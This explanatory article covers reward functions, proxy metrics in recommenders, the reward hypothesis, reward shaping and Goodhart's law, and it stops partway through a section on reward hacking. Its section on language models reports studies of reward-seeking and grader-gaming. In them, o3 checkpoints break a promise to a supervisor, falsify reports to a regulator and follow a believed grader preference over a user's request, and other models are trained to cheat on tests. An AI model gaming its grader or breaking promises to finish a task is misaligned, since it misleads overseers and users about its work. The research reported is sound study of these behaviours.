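# Reward functions and proxy metrics: how a learning system's definition of success shapes it, and why optimising for engagement can do harm

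## What is a reward function, and what is a proxy for success?

A reward function is a rule that gives a learning system a number for each outcome. Training adjusts the system to increase those numbers, so the reward function acts as the system's working definition of success. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving feedback on the results. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go, control robots and choose which video a person sees next.

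Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want. The designers of a video site may want viewers to be glad they watched, but they can't measure that directly, so they count minutes watched. This count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective. The true objective is what the designers or users want, whether or not anyone can measure it.

### States, actions and returns

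Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At each step the system observes a state (the information it has about the situation), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The standard mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and a Markov reward depends only on the latest step.

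*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes video recommendation on YouTube in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state covers the user's demographics and declared interests, the time of day, and a summary of past recommendations and how the user responded to them. An action is a "slate", the handful of videos shown together on the page. Every slate also includes a null item, which represents the user choosing none of the videos. The reward is how much the user engages with what they pick, which could be measured by watch time, a rating, a share or some mixture of these.

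The system should not simply grab the largest reward on offer now, because what it shows today affects whether the user comes back. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from step $t$, $r_{t+k}$ is the reward that arrives $k$ steps later, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards more than earlier ones. Because chance affects what users do, the system tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen.

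The discount factor, $\gamma$, can determine which video a recommender chooses. Suppose one video earns 5 points, after which the viewer leaves for good, while another earns 3 points today and 3 on each of the next two visits. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second video is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13, well above the first video's 5. With $\gamma = 0.3$, it is worth only 4.17, so the first video ranks higher. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate response counts. Ie and colleagues call that approach myopic, and in 2019 they judged that most practical recommenders worked that way.

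A reward of "7" means nothing until one knows which preferences it stands for, as Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Doubling every reward doesn't change how policies rank from best to worse, and that ranking is what the designer has specified.

### The stages of a recommender

A large platform holds too many items to examine each one whenever somebody opens the app, so most recommenders work in stages. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) list four stages in *Learned Ranking Function*, an account of how YouTube orders its videos.

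The first step, candidate generation, is a quick search that cuts the whole catalogue to a short list. This list typically has a few hundred to a few thousand items, and moderation has already removed anything that breaks the platform's rules (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, 2022). Next, a model predicts how the user would behave towards each candidate, such as how likely they are to click and how long they would watch afterwards. The system then combines these predictions into a single score and sorts the candidates by it. Finally, re-ranking compares the items with one another. For example, it can spread out top posts that all come from one creator (*Recommended Selves*, 2026), usually because variety helps long-term engagement.

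Most of the machine learning here goes into predicting behaviour. A model can predict comments very accurately whether they are thanks or insults. Somebody defines success at the third stage, by deciding how much each predicted behaviour counts. Suppose a model gives post A a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, and gives post B a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a comment. If likes and comments count equally, A wins by 21 to 15. With the same predictions, if a comment counts as much as ten likes, B wins by 60 to 30.

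The core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of this kind, but the full version often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*). The feed on X, formerly Twitter, has the same basic design. The company released its ranking code on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). A model derived from its Grok chatbot predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and a weighted combination of these probabilities gives the final score.

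Some newer systems combine the stages in a single model. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes one that generates recommendations directly, at 10.6 per cent of the operating cost of a traditional pipeline. A survey of related work in *Gryphon-v2* (2026) covers several deployed recommenders of this type. Their builders first train them to continue a user's history, then train them again on a reward, which comes from a learned model in some cases and directly from user feedback in others. The definition of success is then part of that second round of training, where an outsider would have a harder time finding it than in a list of weights.

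### Loss, reward, metric and true objective

When people say that a platform "maximises engagement" or "optimises for satisfaction", they can mean at least four different things. YouTube's ranking system illustrates all four.

A loss measures a predictive model's error, and training reduces it. Wu and colleagues train one part of their system to estimate the future reward after a user leaves a page without clicking. Its loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the reward that followed. Another part predicts clicks, and its loss is higher when it gave a low probability to what the user did next. A low loss means only that the forecasts are accurate, whether or not the outcome they forecast is worth having.

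The system ranks videos to obtain a reward. In this case, the main reward measures how satisfied users are with what they watch, and secondary rewards must not fall below set levels.

The company uses a metric to decide whether a new version should go live. Wu and colleagues ran A/B experiments, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. The first release of their system raised a measure of long-term cumulative satisfaction by 0.21 per cent. A later change, which modelled more carefully how people move down a list of videos, added 0.66 per cent, and both went into production.

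The computation does not include the true objective, which is whether viewers are better off for having watched. "Satisfaction", in both the reward and the metric, is a number that engineers construct from data.

The reward and the metric are similar here, but they need not be. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can be said to maximise something. The highest level is company or team goals, such as daily users or revenue. The second is targets over six to twelve months, which teams measure against a group of users who never received the new features. The third is the results of launch experiments lasting a week or two, and the lowest is the predictions inside the ranking formula. A company could rank by predicted clicks, decide what to launch by impressions and report daily users to its investors. A critic who says it chases clicks and a spokesman who says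 it cares about people returning may therefore both be right, because they are describing different levels.

Each of these measurable quantities can diverge from the true objective. Stray and colleagues regard most metrics as proxies for what people care about. They give the example of dwell time, the time a user spends on an item, which will overstate older people's satisfaction if they read more slowly. Such errors are tolerable in a statistic that someone checks once a month, but they matter more when a system optimises for the metric. A measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law), and a system can score highly on the reward as written while failing at its purpose (reward hacking).

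### Can a single number express a goal?

Researchers disagree about whether a reward function could express the true objective, even if everyone agreed on what that objective was. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes and examines this claim. In 2021 Sutton joined David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup in a bolder proposal, "Reward is enough", which holds that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies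 directly to that paper and disputes its preference for a single number.

The main objection comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which Singh and Precup also co-wrote. In the paper, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, using only a Markov reward. Alice may define her task by marking some policies as acceptable, by ranking policies, or by ranking whole sequences of states and actions. The researchers proved that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey.

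One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A Markov reward can be given for moving left from a given square, but it cannot depend on whether the agent moved left before. In a smaller example, Bob passes through two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and Alice wants him to press a different colour in each room. Red-then-green and green-then-red must therefore both be optimal. This requires red and green to be equally good choices in each room. But then red-then-red is also optimal, which Alice wanted to rule out.

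These cases also occur outside contrived puzzles. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets could not be expressed with a reward function, and the number of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found a fast procedure that constructs a suitable reward function if one exists and reports failure if none does. But it needs a full description of the environment, and nobody has one for a billion users.

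Bowling and colleagues showed that, given their reading of its terms, the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if the designer's preferences obey five axioms. Four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical conditions of rational choice. The designer must be able to compare any two prospects, and the rankings must not be circular. If one prospect ranks between two others, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as it. Finally, the independence axiom requires that a preference between two prospects stay the same when each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportion. The fifth axiom, which is new, concerns time. Putting the same event before two possible futures must scale the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor, which becomes the discount. The two-room task violates this fifth axiom, but an ordinary reward is enough if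 the state also records which button Bob pressed last.

Goals with a hard limit are harder to express as a reward function, and they are common in recommendation. Suppose a site wants to maximise viewing time while averaging no more than one complaint per hundred viewings. Video A brings 10 minutes a viewing and no complaints; video B brings 20 minutes a viewing and two complaints per hundred. Showing only A is permitted and showing only B is not, so the site prefers A to B. But the best policy is to toss a coin between them, which averages 15 minutes a viewing and exactly one complaint per hundred. When A is mixed equally into both options, the first is still just A, and the site now prefers the second, which violates independence.

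No fixed penalty for complaints reliably produces the coin toss either. If the penalty for each complaint per hundred is less than 5 minutes, B always scores higher; if it is more, A does; at exactly 5, every mixture ties, including the forbidden ones. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the general point that a goal with constraints may require a randomised policy, whereas with a single reward there is always a best policy without randomness. YouTube's engineers face this kind of problem, since they have to maximise one reward while keeping the others at or above set minimums. Wu and colleagues handle it by adding the rewards together with weights that the system keeps re-estimating.

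*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, by Skalse and Abate, adds risk-averse tasks and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, to the list of exceptions. These exceptions don't contradict the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, who would reply that such goals violate one of their axioms or assumptions. The disagreement is over whether violating one makes a goal irrational or merely inconvenient. A cap on complaints, for example, does not seem irrational.

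A more immediate problem for feeds and chatbots is that nobody knows how to write down the reward. Abel and colleagues cite a remark that it is hard to choose a meaningful penalty for a household robot that scuffs a wall or drops a clean fork. One response is to learn the reward from people. Developers collect human judgements, often choices between two outputs, train a reward model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward for another system. Recommenders use a similar method, which Stray and colleagues describe as common in industry. A small fraction of users answer a survey, and a model predicts from other users' behaviour how they would have answered.

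## How does the reward shape what a system learns?

Training uses a reward the same way whether engineers wrote it by hand or learned it from surveys. The system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored better than usual.

Bhatia and Banerjee (2026), in *Watch a Brain Learn*, demonstrate this with a simulated creature that has four neurons, two for its eyes and two for its flippers. Three numbers determine its behaviour: the strength of the connections that stay on one side of the body, the strength of those that cross over, and its speed in the dark. Before each trial, the program changes these numbers slightly at random. If the creature then finds more light than in earlier trials, the program moves the numbers further in the same direction, without ever showing the creature how to steer.

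### One learning step

A large system has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and random changes to all of them would take far too long to pay off. Policy-gradient methods, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms, put the randomness into the actions instead. After each action they calculate which change to the numbers would make that action more likely, and then use the reward to decide how far to go, and in which direction:

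$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is the full set of adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The term beginning with $\nabla$ is the direction to change $\theta$ to make $a$ more likely. $G$ is the return that followed the action, $b$ is a baseline (usually the average return), and $\alpha$ (alpha) sets the size of the step. The update makes the action more likely if the return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

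The reward enters this formula only through $G$, which sets the size and sign of the step but carries no information about why the action scored well.

### Three videos and three rewards

Suppose a site can show one of three videos. Clickbait has a 0.20 chance of a click and holds each viewer for 1 minute, and 20 per cent of those viewers call it worthwhile. A tutorial has a 0.08 chance of a click, holds viewers for 8 minutes and satisfies 80 per cent of them. An absorbing stream has a 0.10 chance and holds viewers for 12 minutes, but only 25 per cent call it worthwhile. Multiplying these figures gives the average reward each time the site shows a video:

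| Video | Rewarding clicks | Rewarding minutes | Rewarding worthwhile views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | **0.20** | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040 |
| Tutorial | 0.08 | 0.08 × 8 = 0.64 | 0.08 × 0.80 = **0.064** |
| Stream | 0.10 | 0.10 × 12 = **1.20** | 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 |

The system picks a different video under each reward, even though the viewers and the learning algorithm are the same. Most recommenders predict these quantities and sort videos by them, which would lead to the same three choices.

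The policy-gradient update shifts the system towards the stream in small steps. Suppose the system starts by showing each video a third of the time and its reward is minutes watched, so the average reward is 0.68. When someone clicks on the stream and watches for 12 minutes, the reward is 11.32 above average. With one adjustable score per video and a step size of 0.01, this raises the stream's probability from 33.3 to 35.9 per cent. When someone ignores the stream, the reward is 0.68 below average and the probability falls from 33.3 to 33.2 per cent. People ignore it nine times in ten, but the rare large increases outweigh the frequent small decreases. Each showing of the stream earns an average of 0.1 × 11.32 − 0.9 × 0.68 = 0.52 minutes more than the overall average.

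The tutorial starts only 0.04 below average. But as the stream takes over, the average climbs towards 1.2 and the tutorial falls further below it. The system also shows the tutorial less and less, so it collects less data about it and might be slow to detect any rise in its popularity.

In this example, rewarding minutes selects the worst of the three videos, although minutes seem a better proxy than clicks because people rarely spend 12 minutes on something by accident. Out of a thousand showings, the stream it selects produces 25 worthwhile views, the clickbait 40 and the tutorial 64. If 70 per cent of the stream's viewers had called it worthwhile, though, it would have produced 70 such views, and rewarding minutes would have selected the best video.

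### How far ahead the system looks

As a rough rule, a system with discount factor $\gamma$ looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. How much time that covers depends on the length of a step. Ten steps might take one evening if each is a video, but they take more than a week if each is a day.

Suppose the site shows each person one video a day and the reward is still minutes. Half of those who get the stream come back the next day, against 90 per cent of those who get the tutorial. If the site shows the same kind of video every day, its expected return is $r/(1-\gamma p)$, where $r$ is the average daily reward and $p$ is the chance of coming back. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the expected return is 1.6 for the stream and 1.16 for the tutorial. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 2.18 for the stream and 3.37 for the tutorial. The system switches to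 the tutorial at a $\gamma$ of about 0.74.

Looking further ahead does not always help the viewer. If 95 per cent of the stream's audience returned out of habit and the other numbers stayed the same, the stream would be worth 8.28 at $\gamma = 0.9$, more than twice as much as the tutorial. A longer horizon favours whatever brings people back, whether or not it is good for them. It also rewards the system for changing its users. A video that leaves someone with a taste for long streams earns nothing extra for doing so at $\gamma = 0$, but with a longer horizon, the minutes that this person watches next month count in its favour, even if no engineer intended that.

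Long horizons also make learning slow. If someone returns after a month, the system has to work out which of several hundred videos led them to return, and most of the variation between users is unrelated to the videos.

### Rewards along the way

Engineers often add smaller rewards for progress towards the goal, a practice known as reward shaping. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a well-known failure involving an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The intended goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but DeepMind (2020) explains that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which changed the best policy. The boat went round in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

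Suppose, for example, that finishing the race is worth 100 points in all, while a circle through a few blocks is worth 3 points and the boat can repeat it for ever. If each circle counts as one step, endless circling is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$ points. This is 30 points at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the agent does better by finishing. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent looks further ahead and circling is worth 300 points, so it does better by never finishing.

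Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of shaping reward cannot have this effect. The designer first gives every state $s$ a potential, $\Phi(s)$, which is an estimate of how promising that state is. In the boat race it could be the distance covered along the course. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then the change in potential, with the new potential discounted by one step:

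$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When one adds up these bonuses over time, discounting each as usual, every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k F(s_k, s_{k+1}) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some limit, the total bonus depends only on where the agent started. Since the bonus adds the same amount to every policy from that state, it can't change which policy is best. A boat that circles back to its starting point loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

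A fixed bonus for every click lacks this form. The system never loses the bonus afterwards, so it can gain reward through clickbait. A potential-based version could set the potential at 1 while someone is watching and 0 otherwise. The system would gain $\gamma$ when the person clicked and lose 1 a step later when the video ended. After discounting, these cancel exactly, leaving only the main reward, for example whether the viewer called the video worthwhile.

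The theorem guarantees only that the bonus leaves the best policy for the main reward unchanged. It doesn't help if the main reward is itself a poor proxy, and it doesn't guarantee that a system with limited training will find the best policy.

### Does a trained system come to want its reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues against saying that a system such as the boat wants points. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would rather receive the reward and go without pizza than eat the pizza unrewarded. Turner expects that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that primarily value reward for its own sake. On this view, reward shapes the network's habits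 of thought, and there is no reason to assume that the network ends up pursuing reward itself.

In the basic form of the update formula above, the reward is a multiplier applied from outside, which the policy never observes. Once training stops, the policy can keep acting without any reward. Turner later limited the essay's scope to methods of this type, known as model-free policy-gradient methods.

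A good objection, even within that scope, is that a simple training algorithm can produce a complicated network, including one that plans ahead and has a model of how others will judge its work. The formula doesn't rule out a network that aims at a high score, and if such a network scores well, training will strengthen it.

A system can also learn a different aim from the one its designers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. This is known as goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, but running right, seeking the coin and seeking the reward itself would all have earned the same score in training, so training could not favour one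 aim over another.

"Want" is a loaded word to use about a learning system. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a more modest definition, in which a system has a motivation for X if it tends towards actions that it believes will lead to X. This describes behaviour and makes no claim about feelings or any particular mechanism inside the network.

In that sense, seeking reward is different from hacking it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the boat as an example of hacking without seeking, because it scored highly in an unintended way without having any concept of a reward. A coding model might instead seek reward without hacking it. It notices that it could cheat by writing the expected test results into its program, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and writes honest code. It has behaved as intended, but might cheat if it thought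 that nobody was checking. A video recommender trained on minutes watched can be like the boat, keeping people watching all evening without representing minutes as a reward.

### Evidence from language models

Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that pursues its grader's approval acts like one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a way to tell the two apart, described in full in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader, then checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

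Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. The researchers instead trained each model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader prefers a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy of the model trained on documents with these preferences swapped. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

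$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$, here the compact style. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the rival authority $D$ prefers its opposite. In the second term, their preferences are swapped. A positive result means the model's code follows the grader's preference more often than the rival's.

The rival authority is necessary because a model can apply a belief about one authority's preferences to another authority. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues told a model about only one authority at a time. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was told that EU law favoured the compact style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

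They first tried the method on three models, each trained to please one authority: users, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues blame weak training of that model and an existing bias, which is plausible because the unmodified model already favoured the grader. This suggests that changes in the measure are more trustworthy than its absolute level.

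The main experiment looked at such changes across four checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The researchers made 36 versions of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the preference for the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three rivals (users, the leadership and a fictional EU regulation). Preferences among those rivals changed comparatively little. They would probably have grown too if later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The growing preference for the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

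In another test, honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for the task. One version of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
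|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it had seen any documents, so the larger change is the fall to 9 per cent. That fall happened even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. The checkpoint was usually honest when it believed that honesty scored well. A second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

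Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In one, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the preference for the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

The experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's conduct depend on what it thinks its grader rewards, but they leave open whether the model values reward in itself, which Turner denies. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint answered 4. That comes close to choosing the reward over the task, but the researchers chose this transcript as an illustration. Their measure also doesn't separate a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks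 it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

On 4 December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. This doesn't overturn the o3 result, because it was one person's project on a training course and the model and its training were different. But it is evidence against the idea that all reinforcement learning of this kind produces reward-seekers.

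Variety in training may be one reason for the difference. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which every attempt at a task either includes reasoning about the reward or relies on skills specific to that task. Whichever approach scores better becomes more common, and the more the system uses an approach, the faster it improves at it. Reasoning about the reward can win if it scores better at the start, or if it starts level or behind but improves faster. When training includes more kinds of task, the habit of asking what the grader wants can apply to all of them, while a trick for one kind of puzzle may be useless elsewhere. In the model, with enough variety, this habit takes over even if it was very rare at first, provided that it gives some advantage on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including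 the assumption that improving at one approach never helps with the other.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes this kind of reasoning more formal. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it against several training set-ups and models. The paper too predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible apply equally to a wider family of motives, all of which are ways of trying to have one's behaviour selected by training.

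## Why does pursuing a proxy too hard damage the goal?

Selecting strongly for a measurable proxy is enough to make it go wrong, even if the learning system doesn't want its reward. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in Britain, observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it for control. The later, better-known version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

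### Four ways for watch time to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a proxy can go wrong. All four can affect a site that ranks videos by minutes watched.

Regressional failure comes from noise in the proxy. A video can get a lot of watch time because people valued it, or because some of them fell asleep while it was playing. The videos with the most watch time have usually benefited from some of this noise, so they are worth less than their watch time suggests.

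Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal are correlated. Longer viewing may well go with greater enjoyment among people who watch for between five minutes and an hour, but it may not among people still watching at four in the morning. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) distinguishes two versions. In one, a factor that hardly mattered before, such as tiredness, comes to dominate. In the other, the system enters a new regime, as when an occasional pastime becomes a nightly habit.

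In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. For example, people watch good videos for longer, so watch time is correlated with quality. But autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, can increase watch time without improving any of the videos.

Adversarial failure involves other people with their own aims. Creators who learn that minutes watched count may hold back the answer to a question until the last thirty seconds of a video.

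*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether regressional failure belongs on the list, suggesting that it may be only the error one should expect from any imperfect correlation. The arithmetic partly supports this objection.

### When noise only disappoints

Suppose that the value of videos to viewers follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Each video's score is its value plus independent normal noise with the same mean and variance. If a video scores 3, how valuable is it likely to be? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula:

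$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[V] + (s - \mathbb{E}[V] - \mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Here $V$ is the value, $X$ is the noise and $S = V + X$ is the score. With these numbers, the expected value of $V$ is 3 × ½ = 1.5. If the noise had four times the variance of $V$, the expected value of $V$ would be 0.6.

The video is disappointing, but choosing it was not a mistake. Although a video that scores 4 has an expected value of only 2, a higher score still means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only mechanism at work, true value would always rise with the proxy.

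*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to overcome, because a designer can correct for it with Bayes' rule. The correction gives a more accurate forecast, 1.5 instead of the raw score of 3. But if every score is equally noisy, it halves them all and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change only when some scores are noisier than others, such as those of new videos with few viewers.

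### When noise removes the gain

The result depends on the shape of the noise distribution. Normally distributed noise is light-tailed, so huge errors are rare enough that a very high score almost always reflects some real value. Extreme errors are much more common with heavy-tailed noise.

Suppose the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^3$, for any $x$ above 1. Then about one video in a thousand has an error above 10, while almost none has a value above 10. So nearly every video that scores above 10 does so because of error. Since the error is unrelated to value, these videos are only slightly better than average.

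| Videos scoring above | Average value with normal noise | Average value with heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 0.1 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both patterns in general, provided the error is independent of value. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of the value is sufficiently lighter, then as the threshold rises, the expected value of whatever passes it returns to the plain average. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and value has no upper limit, expected value grows without limit.

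In the heavy-tailed case, strict selection is useless but does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of the law. In the strong form, optimisation makes things worse than before. They too find that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

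Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard. When developers train a chatbot on a reward model, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

$P(x)$ is the new model's probability of giving output $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the old model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, a policy can gain any amount of reward with almost no KL divergence. In the example above, errors over a million have a natural probability of $10^{-18}$. A policy that raises this to one in 100,000, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 15 points of average reward, all of it from error, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003.

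Real reward models may not be this bad. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text strings with extremely high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

But light-tailed errors guarantee a good result only if they are independent of value, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models don't meet this condition. In their example, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value, but affect only middling items. Strict selection then picks middling items, because very high scores come from large errors more often than from real excellence.

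### Rewarding part of what people want

So far the proxy has included everything of value, plus noise, but a proxy can also leave something of value out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world in which people care about several attributes but the system's reward covers only some of them. People want more of every attribute, but because the attributes share a limited resource, such as attention, past some point more of one means less of another.

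Their own example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue (standing for watch time or clicks), quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the shared limit is that their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that the site begins with a varied feed that earns little, and then increases the two rewarded attributes equally:

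| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | **14.14** | 14.14 |

The first half of this process increases utility, even though the proxy is incomplete. After that, the site's proxy score keeps rising while its utility falls, eventually below where it started.

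Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so it would not yet have settled.

A further theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Write $C(s) \le 0$ for the states $s$ that the shared resources allow, and $U(s)$ for their true utility. The set

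$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact (closed and bounded) for every level $u$. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any fixed proxy that omits something and any level of utility one cares to name, the system eventually ends up below that level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

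These theorems describe where an optimiser ends up if it never stops. They don't determine when the peak comes, so they can't show that a particular platform has passed it. In practice, improving one attribute can also improve another for a long time before the two conflict, as when a more varied feed keeps people subscribed. A platform can also set a minimum for an omitted attribute, for example through its moderation rules.

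### Is any proxy completely safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy could never mislead, however a system optimises it. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

$J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. The pair is unhackable if switching policies can never raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return.

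Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one set of rooms higher than another set that the owner values more.

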